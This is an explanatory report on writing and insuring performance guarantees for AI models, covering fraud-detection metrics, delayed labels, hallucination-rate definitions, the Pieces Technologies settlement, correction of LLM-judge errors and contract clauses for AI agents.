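Vendors have a reason to buy such cover separately. A technology company usually carries errors and omissions insurance, which covers clients' claims that its work was faulty. Armilla's *AI Insurance* (2026) states that these policies commonly exclude liabilities a company takes on by contract, and that many performance guarantees fall under that exclusion. Armilla has an interest in saying so, but the bank should still ask whether its vendor's existing insurance would pay for a broken 95% promise.

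The liability policy goes further than the 2024 terms by covering *model drift*, the gradual decline of a model's performance over time (Insurance Journal, 2025). In an example in Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*, a lender's model misclassifies applicants after a shift in its input data, and the policy covers a partner bank's claim for its losses. Under the 2024 sample terms, Armilla could have disputed a claim like that. In another example, which is close to a performance trigger, the policy lists an order-accuracy metric for an AI purchasing agent and covers clients' claims when the agent falls below it. The limits are up to $25 million per insured company and $5 million per model.

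A liability policy pays only when someone else makes a claim against the insured company. If the bank owned it, the policy would not cover the bank's own losses from undetected fraud. If the vendor owned it, the bank could claim against the vendor, but would need legal grounds, such as a broken warranty.

Armilla's best-documented customer is MKIII, which sells credit unions a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. MKIII drew on more than 5 million past loan records. Armilla (2025) reports that it tested the model's accuracy, fairness and robustness, and that its warranty compensates lenders for verified losses if accuracy falls below the thresholds it checked.

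Lucas's *AI makes mistakes?*, drawing on a Financial Times report, describes the cover more narrowly. It pays if borrowers default more often than the model predicted and the gap is due to the model's "excess errors", but not if the defaults are caused by interest rates, economic shocks or new regulation.

That restriction makes an easy measurement hard. Suppose the model predicts 20 defaults in 1,000 loans and 35 borrowers default in a year when unemployment has risen. The 35 defaults are easy to count, but dividing the extra 15 between the model and the economy requires an estimate of what a sound model would have predicted for that year, and the two sides' experts may well disagree about it. Munich Re, which also backs MKIII, lists "shifts in borrower behavior" among the causes it covers, but a recession affects a lender mainly by changing how its borrowers behave. The parties could avoid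 most of the argument by agreeing on a benchmark in advance, such as the default rate on similar loans at other lenders, and counting only the excess over it.

The question matters because the lenders rely on the insurance. MKIII's co-founder told the Financial Times that its main value is letting lenders hold less capital against the loans. MKIII's lenders have together bought tens of millions of dollars of cover, which the company expects to support hundreds of millions in home loans. A dispute about causes is most likely after a recession, when a lender with less capital most needs prompt payment.

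### When a guarantee counts as insurance

A company generally needs a licence to sell insurance, and a vendor that promises to pay when its model underperforms may come close to selling it. Selarnick and Hoffnagle (2025), in *A Regulatory Assessment of AI Performance Guarantees*, explain how American law distinguishes such guarantees from insurance. States regulate insurance, and their tests differ. Courts in several states look at the "principal object and purpose" of a contract. A guarantee that is incidental to another legitimate business, such as selling software, may escape regulation even if it fits the technical definition of insurance. Regulators also consider how much control the company making the promise has over the risk. A vendor of fraud models, for example, controls how it trains and tests them but not which new methods criminals try.

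Selarnick and Hoffnagle found no precedent on AI guarantees and call the area a legal grey zone. They advise vendors who want to stay outside insurance law to keep the payout limit close to the product's price and to include the cost of the guarantee in that price, since regulators look more closely at separate fees. They also suggest excluding chance events beyond the vendor's reasonable control and not marketing the guarantee as a major new offering.

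The vendor in the running example would violate part of this advice, because its payments can reach $100,000 a quarter, or $400,000 a year, on a model that costs $240,000. The limit and exclusions in Armilla's 2024 sheet follow the advice, which may partly explain why they were written that way. But Armilla charged a separate premium and did not sell the model, which makes its warranty look more like insurance. Armilla now offers coverage that it describes as available only through licensed surplus lines brokers, who place risks with insurers not licensed in the buyer's state.

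Excluding events beyond the vendor's control makes the guarantee safer for the vendor but less useful to the bank, because it excludes new criminal methods, which are probably the bank's greatest worry. Even if an insurer backs the vendor, the vendor's own promise to the bank still has to pass the incidental test. The cleaner solution is for the vendor to give a modest warranty on the things it controls and for the bank to buy the rest of the cover from a licensed insurer.

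Insurance law also usually requires the policyholder to have an *insurable interest*, meaning that it stands to lose if the insured event happens. The bank loses money on missed frauds, and the vendor loses money when it has to honour its warranty, so both should qualify. An investor with no connection to either company would have no insurable interest and would only be betting on the model's recall.

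Fixed payouts raise a further problem because the law traditionally treats insurance as compensation for a loss, and a parametric policy can pay without one. DLA Piper's *Global Parametric Insurance Law Guide*, in which local lawyers answer the same questions for each country, shows how much the legal treatment of these policies varies, even within Africa.

| Country | Treatment of fixed payouts |
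|---|---|
| Nigeria | The regulator recognises parametric contracts as insurance but must approve new products |
| Mauritius | Local lawyers see no obstacle in the Insurance Act 2005; no court has tested the point |
| Mozambique | No specific recognition, but the law lists cover for natural elements, which insurers could write on parametric terms |
| Ethiopia | The law defines insurance as indemnity; a micro-insurance directive allows weather index cover if reinsurance is in place |
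| Burundi | The 2020 insurance law makes no provision for it |

The openings in Ethiopia and Mozambique are for weather and other natural events, so a bank there could not easily use them for a fixed $100,000 payment when a fraud model's recall falls. Mosaic's "parametric-like" cover largely avoids this problem. Bertram told The Royal Gazette that regulators are comfortable with it because it indemnifies payments the vendor owes under a contract, which insurers already do widely. The indemnity therefore helps legally as well as commercially.

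### The market in 2026

These guarantees are a small part of an insurance market that is mostly avoiding AI. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Allen (2026) reports that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators have approved more than 80% of such requests. The specialist policies, including aiSure and Armilla's, cover at most $25 million to $50 million per insured company. Allen thinks insurers cannot yet verify how their customers use AI, so they cannot price the risk with confidence.

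*The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the research organisation RAND by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson, suggests that insurers have responded less uniformly. According to a summary by Hinton (2026), *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, some insurers exclude AI losses and a few cover them, but the largest group has policies that don't mention AI. Customers with these policies may have cover, but they may have to fight for it. RAND had no data on how many insurers have adopted the industry's standard exclusions, and Allen notes that AIG obtained permission for one without any current plan to use it. The "retreat" he describes is therefore clearer in the regulatory filings than in the policies customers hold.

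RAND also found that no insurer had filed a standalone AI policy in the admitted market, where insurers hold a state licence. A bank that wants such cover must look to the surplus lines market or to a vendor's warranty. Allen cites a finding by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that AI vendors typically give no performance warranty and cap their liability at twelve months of fees. For the bank that cap would be $240,000, the same as Armilla's 2024 limit, but without a performance warranty the bank would have trouble showing that the vendor owed it anything.

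## Which metric should the clause name, and can it be measured?

A performance warranty can be worthless to a bank if the vendor can meet the promised number without stopping much fraud, or if nobody can compute that number. The vendor in the running example promises recall. To judge whether recall is the right metric, the bank needs the model's full results for a quarter. In that quarter, the model flags 10,000 of the 1,000,000 transactions, and 1,920 of the flagged transactions are fraud.

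| | Fraud | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,920 | 8,080 | 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 989,920 | 990,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

This kind of table is called a *confusion matrix*. Recall comes from the fraud column and is 1,920 of 2,000, or 96%. Precision comes from the flagged row and is 1,920 of 10,000, or 19.2%. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were correct, which is 1,920 plus 989,920 out of 1,000,000, or 99.18%.

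The model is therefore less accurate than a program that approves every payment, which is right 99.8% of the time. A clause promising 99.5% accuracy would penalise the vendor's model and pass that program. The international specification ISO/IEC TS 4213, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023), advises against comparing models by accuracy unless the classes are reasonably balanced, and here genuine payments outnumber fraudulent ones by 499 to 1.

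### Limiting false alarms

A promise about recall alone has the opposite weakness. A program that flags every transaction catches all 2,000 frauds and exceeds the promised 95%, but it also stops 998,000 genuine payments. The vendor could raise recall in a less extreme way by lowering the score at which the model flags a transaction, which would also stop more genuine payments.

The clause therefore needs a second number that limits false alarms. The parties might choose a precision floor of 15%, but precision depends on how much fraud is attempted. If attempts halved to 1,000 a quarter and the model flagged the same shares of fraudulent and genuine transactions as before, it would catch 960 frauds with 9,048 alarms. Precision would drop to 10.6%, putting the vendor in breach because fraud attempts had fallen. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation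 Under Delayed Labels*, explain that precision and accuracy change with the share of positive cases, while recall and specificity (the share of genuine cases that the model does not flag) do not.

Capping alarms at 1.2% of all transactions avoids most of this problem. The cap allows 12,000 alarms, and the model would raise 9,048 if fraud halved and 11,904 if it doubled. The bank can also count alarms on the same day, without knowing which were right.

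Alternatively, the parties could combine both errors into a single cost. Suppose a missed fraud costs $500, as before, and a false alarm costs $5 in staff time and customer annoyance. The model's errors then cost $80,400 a quarter, compared with $1,000,000 for flagging nothing and $4,990,000 for flagging everything. A ceiling of $100,000 would let the vendor accept more of one error in exchange for fewer of the other. A model that missed 120 frauds but raised only 4,000 false alarms would cost the bank $80,000, slightly less than the current model, but the vendor would owe money for it under the 95% promise. However, the parties would have to agree on the cost of each error in advance.

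Machine learning researchers often combine precision and recall into an *F-score*, and the ISO specification includes a version with a weight, β, for recall. This score is a poor choice for a contract. The specification describes β as how much more important recall is than precision, but the formula squares it, so a drafter who wants a missed fraud to count 100 times as much as a false alarm must set β to 10. The score also changes with how common fraud is, because it includes precision.

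### An average or a floor for each group

Overall recall gives every fraud the same weight. Suppose the quarter's 2,000 frauds are worth $1,000,000 and the 80 that the model misses average $2,500 each. Recall is 96% by number but only 80% by value, and the bank loses $200,000 instead of the $40,000 it would lose if the missed frauds were of average size. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) measures the risk of approving payments automatically by both number and value, and a contract could do the same.

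An overall figure can also hide a weak group, as Malawi's national rainfall average hid regional droughts. In the ISO specification's worked example, a model sorts 4,964 items into three classes and gets 86% of them right, but only 29% of the smallest class. Its *macro average*, which gives each class's recall equal weight, is 70%. The specification recommends the macro average when every class matters equally.

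Even a macro average can hide a failure when there are many groups. If the bank tracked 20 types of fraud and the model caught every case of 19 types but only 20% of the last, the macro average would be 96%. A floor for each type, such as 80% recall, would expose the failure. But results for small groups are erratic, and adding floors makes it more likely that the model misses one by chance. With 20 independent floors and a 5% chance of missing each by bad luck, the model would miss at least one 64% of the time.

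Some groups may have no cases in a given quarter. Recall is then zero divided by zero, and Prati and de Faria note that software often reports this as 0 or 1 by default. A 0 could make the vendor pay for a type of fraud that nobody attempted. Prati and de Faria recommend reporting no value instead. The contract could also carry a group's cases forward until there are, say, 50.

The vendor may also prefer to average across its customers. If it had ten banks of equal size, nine with 96% recall and one with 87%, pooled recall would be 95.1% and the tenth bank would receive nothing. Each bank should insist on a figure calculated from its own transactions.

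### What the bank can observe

These figures assume that somebody knows which of the 1,000,000 transactions are fraudulent, but the bank doesn't. The 80 missed frauds are among 990,000 unflagged transactions. According to *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022), a bank's investigators can check only some of the alerts, and other transactions stay unlabelled unless customers report them. Some customers rarely look at their statements, so they may not notice a fraud to report.

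Reports also take time. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) puts the typical delay for a *chargeback*, a cardholder's demand to reverse a payment, at nearly a month. It adds that some cardholders never notice a fraud and that some chargebacks are unrelated to fraud. In the card system measured in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, and 30% within a day.

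Missing labels make recall look better than it is. Suppose the model caught 1,800 frauds and missed 200, for a true recall of 90%. If cardholders reported only 80 of the missed frauds, the bank would calculate recall as 1,800 out of 1,880, or 95.7%, and the vendor would owe nothing.

*Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI data agents, shows that a missing theft label can be weak evidence of innocence. Its courier theft records are simulated, so its designers know who the thieves are. Of 659 couriers warned in the first half of the year, the risk system deactivated 203, of whom 199 were thieves. But 254 of the 456 couriers it never deactivated were also thieves.

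Late labels can make precision look worse than it is. In *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), a method flagged 466 accounts, of which only 81 had a fraud label, so its precision appeared to be 17%. The researchers checked a random 20 of the other 385 about 15 months later. The platform had deactivated all 20, apparently for payment fraud, so the true precision was probably at least 87%.

Blocked payments are even harder to label, because no chargeback arrives to show whether the alarm was right. If the parties counted all 10,000 flagged payments as fraud, recall would be 99.2%. Engineers can infer the missing labels. In *SR-Fraud* (2026), a system that used inferred labels improved recall by 12.3 percentage points over a fixed model, compared with 15.0 points for one that used the true labels. That 2.7-point gap may be acceptable for tuning a model, but the bank's vendor has a margin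 of only one point.

Deng proves that no calculation on the existing records can fill this gap. Until the labels for current payments arrive, the records are consistent with every approved payment being genuine and with every one being fraudulent. The bank needs new labels and an assumption about how closely current payments resemble the older ones it has already checked.

### Audits, released payments and a closing date

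The bank can get new labels by checking unflagged payments at random. A simple random sample of 10,000 would contain, on average, less than one of the 80 missed frauds. A *stratified* audit finds more by dividing the payments into groups and sampling the riskier groups more heavily. Suppose the 20,000 unflagged payments with the highest fraud scores contain 60 of the missed frauds. If the bank checks 5,000 of them at random, it should find about 15 frauds, each of which represents four in that group.

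The other 970,000 payments contain the remaining 20 frauds. If the bank checks 9,700 of them, it has about an 18% chance of finding at least one fraud. Finding just one would count as 100 missed frauds and lower estimated recall to about 92%, enough to trigger a payment under the clause. Estimating errors this rare takes very large samples, so the parties might audit only the high-score group and rely on customer reports for the rest.

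Each check means asking a cardholder whether the payment was genuine. At $10 a call, 5,000 calls a quarter would cost $50,000, and the bank pays only $60,000 a quarter for the model. Text messages would be cheaper, but the people who ignore them may differ from those who answer. Deng simulated audits on three sets of financial data and found a similar trade-off. Too few audits delayed the point at which automation was justified, and too many used up the analysts' time that it was supposed to save.

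The bank can release a small random share of blocked payments and wait to see which ones turn out to be fraud. Releasing 2% of the 10,000 flagged payments would let through 200, including about 38 frauds, and cost the bank about $19,000. Each fraud in the sample would represent 50 frauds among the flagged payments. If the sample happened to contain only 30, the estimate would be 1,500 frauds caught, and with 80 misses recall would be 94.9%, just short of the promise. The bank would do better to ask every affected cardholder about a blocked payment and use a smaller number of releases to check the answers. Staff must not choose which payments to release, because they would probably pick the harmless-looking ones.

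The parties also need a fixed date on which the labels become final. Banks tend to check alerts quickly, while reports of missed fraud arrive slowly, so an early date favours the vendor. If only 40 of the 80 misses had been reported, recall would appear to be 98%. The 90-day limit in the draft clause leaves ample time for most chargebacks. It should run from the date of each transaction, because counting from the end of the quarter would give a payment on 1 January three more months than one on 31 March.

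*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the wait for labels the "blind period" and warns that confirming a suspected problem can take six months or longer. Prati and de Faria estimate performance in the meantime by counting each unlabelled case according to the model's own probabilities. This recovered the true recall on some real data, but the estimate's accuracy depends on those probabilities. The bank could use the estimate as an early warning, but payments should wait for the labels, because they would otherwise depend on the output of the vendor's model.

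### The Pieces settlement

"Fraud" has a fairly settled meaning, but "hallucination", the usual term for a false or misleading statement by an AI system, does not. A dispute in Texas centered on how one company had used the word.

Pieces Technologies, based in Dallas, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. In August 2023, it announced that the software had written more than a million summaries with a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1%, and that the company guaranteed its low rate by contract (Pieces Technologies, 2023). It later advertised a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" rate of less than 1 per 100,000. These two limits are equal, and both are a hundred times stricter than the 2023 figure.

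The advertised rate, as lawyers quote it in Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024), has no unit. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had by then produced more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate was per summary, as the chief executive's 2023 target of one error in a million summaries suggests, those summaries would contain at most about 54 severe errors. If it was per statement and each summary had 20 statements, they could contain more than 1,000.

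At least four major Texas hospitals were using the software and sending patient data to Pieces in real time. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton investigated Pieces under the state's consumer protection law. His office alleged that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived the hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. He announced a settlement on 18 September 2024. According to Law360, it was the first settlement by a state attorney general over generative AI under such a law.

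Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. In Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company objected to the press release, saying the agreement didn't mention safety and dealt only with how it reported hallucination rates. Pieces had spent several years building its own system for grading errors by severity, and it said no industry-wide system existed.

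The agreement imposed no financial penalty and lasts five years, although the attorney general can end it after one. According to HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, Pieces must explain what its advertised metrics mean and how it calculates them, and must give customers documentation on the data and models behind its products, their intended uses and their known limitations.

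The agreement did not establish the true rate. A hospital trying to enforce the 2023 guarantee would probably have struggled to establish it too, because the seller's own grading system determined which errors were severe.

### One name, two denominators

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, also publishes a "hallucination rate", but calculates it differently. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions and lets the model decline to answer. The company divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined or got partly right.

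In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. About 12% of its answers were therefore wrong. Dividing that 12% by the 21% of questions it did not get right gives a hallucination rate of about 57%. The rate would be about 12% if it were calculated over all questions.

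With this denominator, a better model can have a worse rate. Suppose a model answered 70% of questions correctly and 12% wrongly, and declined the other 18%. Its rate would be 40%. If a new version correctly answered half of the questions the old one declined, and gave the same number of wrong answers, its rate would rise to 57%. A clause with a 50% ceiling would penalize the vendor for this improvement.

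Even specialists can confuse the two versions. The newsletter article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but reports 54% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 88% for the same model. Under that definition, the model's right and wrong answers would add up to 142% of the total.

The test also changes. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' net scores fell even though the models had not changed. A contract that relies on a public test should therefore specify the test's version.

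### What a metric definition must state

The ISO specification ends with a list of what an assessment should report. The list includes the source, size and composition of the test data, how the assessors established the ground truth and how reliable it is, the numbers of right and wrong answers at representative settings, and the hardware and software versions. This is a good starting point, but a contract also needs a deadline for labels and rules for unresolved cases and rounding.

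The clause also needs to specify whether it counts cards or payments, because criminals often use a stolen card more than once. If a criminal makes four payments and the model flags only the third, it has detected the stolen card but only one of the four fraudulent payments.

| The definition must state | In the bank's clause |
|---|---|
| Unit | One card transaction |
| Formula | Confirmed frauds that the model flagged, divided by all confirmed frauds |
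| Cases | All of this bank's card transactions in a named quarter |
| Ground truth | Payments the cardholder did not authorise, as confirmed by investigators; two investigators label a shared sample to show how often they agree |
| Closing date | 90 days after each transaction |
| Unresolved cases | When cardholders don't reply about blocked payments, the parties assume the same share of fraud as among those who do |
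| Model setting | The alarm score agreed at signing, with alarms on at most 1.2% of transactions |
| Groups | 80% recall for each fraud type with at least 50 confirmed cases; smaller groups carry forward |
| Rounding | None; 94.96% is below 95% |

A contract that cites ISO 4213 should also name the edition. A draft successor, ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026), was registered in May and covers more kinds of model, so "ISO 4213" alone could soon refer to a different text.

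## How can a trigger be written for generated text and for AI agents?

Suppose the vendor also sells the bank an assistant that writes replies to cardholders whose payments the fraud model has blocked. The assistant runs on a *large language model*, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write new text. The fraud model gives one of two answers, and the bank can compare each with a label. The assistant's replies have no such label, since two replies can differ in every sentence and both be right. A reply can also be polite and complete but wrong about the bank's refund rules, or accurate but missing the phone number the customer needs.

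Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI*, a white paper from the time of GPT-4, also explains that generative tasks usually have no single correct output, so judging the result is partly subjective, and that readers may not notice a false statement until later. Munich Re first insured a language model in 2019 and offers to cover such models against false or harmful output if the contract meets certain conditions.

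### Munich Re's conditions

Munich Re ties the evaluation to one specified task because a model's skill varies widely between tasks. GPT-4 reached the 99th percentile on the verbal section of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, but did considerably worse on the quantitative section and could not solve complex programming contest problems. No single threshold would describe its performance on all three. The developer must also define which inputs the model accepts, for example by restricting their topics and format. The bank's clause could cover English messages about a blocked or disputed card payment and exclude questions about mortgages.

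The parties then have to agree on what counts as an error, and Munich Re wants very clear definitions of false information, hallucination and harmful content. For the bank, an error could be any reply that gives an amount, date or rule that contradicts the bank's records or published terms. Anyone with the records can apply this definition, although it misses replies that are true but unhelpful. Munich Re also suggests comparing the numbers a model uses internally to represent the meaning of a reply and of the expected answer. A court would find this method harder to follow, and "we will refund you" and "we will not refund you" might get similar numbers.

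The tests must cover the whole range of inputs or at least a representative sample. If the data are too sensitive for that, as in medicine or law, Munich Re accepts continuous testing with human feedback. The bank may need this option because its messages contain account details.

The cover is indemnity insurance, so a bank that sent hundreds of wrong replies but lost no money would receive nothing. Munich Re may pause the guarantee or move the threshold if the foundation model, the general-purpose model the application is built on, gets worse.

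### Three ways to score a reply

The simplest method is to score something that happened. If the assistant promises a refund, the payment system shows whether the money arrived. If an AI system writes software, tests show whether it works. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, uses code for every check that a program can decide, such as whether a cited rule exists, whether the amounts add up and whether the system had permission to act. An outside expert who has the logs can rerun these checks and get the same result, which avoids disagreement between graders. But the checks cover only part of what the bank cares about. The refund may go to a customer who had no right to it, and the payment log doesn't show whether the assistant's explanation made sense.

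Human graders can judge the explanation with a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. An outsider can verify their scores by giving the same replies to other graders, but this is convincing only if graders tend to agree. Three studies measured agreement between two people and between a person and an AI judge: *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) for narrow technical answers, *GDPval* (2025) for professional work, and *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) for open-ended business cases.

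| Work graded | Measure of agreement | Two people | Person and AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux exam answers | Weighted kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.948 | 0.886 for the best AI judge |
| Professional work | Share of identical verdicts | 70.8% | 65.7% |
| Business cases | Share of scores within ten points of each other | 46.7% | 40% |

The studies used different measures, but people clearly agreed more about Linux commands than about business cases. If two graders judged 400 of the assistant's replies and disagreed as often as the experts in *GDPval* did, they would disagree on 117 of them, while a 95% promise allows only 20 bad replies out of 400.

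Better rubrics can reduce the disagreement. In the business study, experts wrote their own rubrics, which averaged 10.7 criteria, and two experts' rubrics differed by 3.6 criteria on average, so the bank and its vendor should agree on one rubric before they sign. *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026), a study of physics exams, found that AI scores were most reliable when the criteria rested on explicit evidence. Both people and AI were less consistent when a criterion called for overall judgment. "Gives the correct deadline for disputing the payment" is a better criterion than "is helpful".

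An AI judge is a model that scores another system's outputs. Two setups tested in *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) cost between 0.1 and 1.5 cents per comparison, which is cheap enough to score every reply. Anyone with the same judge, instructions and stored replies can rerun the scoring, as long as the judge's developer still offers that version. But a rerun shows only what scores the judge gives, and those scores may be wrong.

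Soumik measured the biases of five judges, all since replaced by newer models. The largest bias was towards formatting. On 30 pairs of answers that differed only in whether they used headings and bullet points or plain prose, two people chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Three judges favoured longer answers and one favoured shorter ones. The order of the two answers had little effect. The best setup agreed with people 71% of the time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested six judges that pick a score from a rubric and found that the order of the score options biased their choices. The parties can reduce this bias by rotating the order over several gradings.

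The choice of judge can also favour one party. The judge in *GDPval* was based on OpenAI's GPT-5, and it agreed less with human experts when grading the work of OpenAI's own capable models. The bank should therefore avoid a judge from the company whose model it is testing. Adding more judges may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones tended to make the same errors, even when they came from different companies. Agreement among three strong judges is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

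### Correcting a judge's errors

If the parties know how often a judge errs, they can correct its results. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that fails 10% of correct answers and passes 30% of incorrect ones. Suppose the bank uses this judge on 10,000 replies, of which 9,500 are correct. The judge passes 8,550 of the correct replies and 150 of the incorrect ones, 8,700 in all, or 87%. The vendor has kept its 95% promise, but under the linear clause described earlier, at $10,000 a point, it would owe $80,000.

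Even a perfect assistant would score only 90% with this judge, so the vendor could never meet the target. A bad assistant would score too high, getting 66% if only 60% of its replies were correct.

The reported rate is 0.9 times the true rate plus 0.3 times the share of incorrect replies. The true rate is therefore the reported rate minus 0.3, divided by 0.6. For the bank, that is 0.57 divided by 0.6, or 95%. Statisticians call this calculation the Rogan–Gladen correction.

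The parties can estimate the judge's error rates by having people and the judge score the same replies, for example another 1,000 drawn at random from that quarter.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders say correct | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Graders say incorrect | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

The judge failed 95 of the 950 correct replies and passed 15 of the 50 incorrect ones, which gives the 10% and 30% that the formula needs. *Prediction-powered inference* is a simpler method. In the sample, the judge's pass rate was eight points below the graders', so the parties add eight points to its 87%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this method is more precise than Rogan–Gladen with large samples. A refined version gives the judge's scores less weight when they are less informative.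 For the bank's example, the paper's formulas give the following margins of error, within which the estimate would fall about 19 times in 20.

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 replies | 87% | ±0.7 points, around the wrong figure |
| Rogan–Gladen | 95% | ±3.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 95% | ±2.1 points |
| Graders alone, 1,000 replies | 95% | ±1.4 points |
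| Prediction-powered inference, weighted | 95% | ±1.3 points |

The judge's 10,000 scores add almost nothing to the 1,000 human ones, so the bank would do nearly as well without this judge. A judge that failed only 2% of correct replies and passed 5% of incorrect ones would be worth having, because the weighted method would then bring the margin down to about 0.9 points. Human graders alone would need to score about 2,500 replies to match that.

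A small sample can make the corrected rate less accurate than the uncorrected one. Among 100 human-scored replies, about five would be incorrect. If the judge marked only two of those five as incorrect, the Rogan–Gladen formula would put the true rate at 90%, and the vendor would owe $50,000 because of two or three replies. One data set in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three examples of one kind of answer, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

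A judge's error rates also depend on which model's answers it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, scored judges on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. The vendor therefore cannot use error rates measured on a different product. The sample has to consist of the assistant's own replies, and the parties need a new sample when the model changes.

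Human graders make mistakes too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that parties who treat human scores as the truth are measuring how often the judge agrees with the graders. A contract can avoid this problem by defining a correct reply as one that most of a named panel accepts, though the panel's mistakes then become basis risk.

### One attempt or several

A language model can answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models six times on each of 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four that test the same skill with different details. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average chance of getting 16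 tries in a row right, four at each question in a group, was 86%. The test includes only questions that some model had already failed, so models should make fewer errors in ordinary work, but the two measures would still differ.

If errors came at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would succeed on all 16 tries for only about 60% of questions. The actual figure is higher because errors cluster on certain questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try.

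A clause that counts one attempt per case gives the bank the right total number of errors. If 10,000 customers each ask one question and 97% of the replies are correct, 300 customers get a wrong answer. But, like overall recall, the total can hide a group of customers whom the assistant fails every time. It is also a poor measure of how reliably the assistant repeats a task. If the assistant does a task once a month with a 97% chance of success each time, and errors are independent, it has a 69% chance of getting through a year without a mistake.

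A promised percentage means little unless the clause specifies how many attempts must succeed. Six of the 18 models reached 95% on a single try. Three reached it when all four tries at the same question had to be right, and none did when all 16 tries had to be right.

The clause should also count the first reply the customer received, because letting the vendor rerun failed cases would make the target much easier to meet. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model in the test, scored 69% on one try, 84% when one success in four tries was enough, and 53% when all four had to succeed.

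A trigger also needs a rule for refusals. Safety filters stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on 1.6% of its runs, and counting those as failures lowered its score on the strictest measure from 67% to 63%. Kelly and colleagues used an AI judge, then had a second model review the answers the judge had failed. The second model found only 3% of them possibly right. It did not review the answers the judge had passed, so the review provides only one of the two error rates needed for the correction.

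### Clauses for agents

If the bank lets its assistant unblock cards and issue refunds, the assistant becomes an agent, and the clause has to cover what it does as well as what it writes. In AgentSLA, the language described earlier, Jouneaux and Cabot account for unpredictable behavior by giving each metric an uncertainty value and each source of measurements a confidence score. Their worked example sets the uncertainty to zero, which is reasonable for a waiting time but not for a success rate based on graders' scores. The parties can also make a target conditional, for example on the bank's own payment system being available.

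AgentSLA can also express a limit on drift, where drift is the average over the latest window minus the average over the previous window. If the assistant's success rate fell from 97% to 95.5% in a month, it would breach a one-point limit on drift while still above 95%. But a rate that fell by 0.9 points every month would never breach that limit, so the clause also needs a minimum success rate.

Song proposes a *behaviour contract*, which lists what an agent must do, what it must not do and when it must decline to act because evidence is missing. In one scenario, a customer asks an agent whether a product review meets the shop's guidelines, but the service that holds the guidelines is down. The agent must leave the review unpublished, say it cannot retrieve the guidelines and pass the case to a person, even if the customer presses for a guess.

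Under a behaviour contract, each case is marked as a pass, a fail or, if the grader could not reach a conclusion, indeterminate. Song counts indeterminate verdicts as failures under safety rules and rules about declining to act. Under quality rules, Song leaves them out of the denominator and reports them separately. Suppose 930 of the assistant's 1,000 cases pass, 40 fail and 30 are indeterminate. Leaving out the indeterminate cases gives 930 out of 970, or 95.9%, and the vendor owes nothing. Counting them as failures gives 93%, and the vendor owes $20,000. Leaving them out is fair if the grader is at fault, but it also helps a vendor whose replies are too vague to grade. The parties could leave out indeterminate cases only up to 1% of all cases and count any others as failures, which would give 930 out of 990, or 93.9%.

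Measuring safety separately from quality prevents a good average from hiding a serious fault. Song gives the example of an update that raises accuracy from 86% to 91% but makes the agent 4% worse at respecting a compliance limit, such as not leaking personal data. Song also counts the cases an agent passes to a person unnecessarily, so that the agent cannot meet its safety targets by handing over everything. The method is plausible, but there is little evidence yet of how well it works, because Song's two case studies are illustrations, not controlled experiments.

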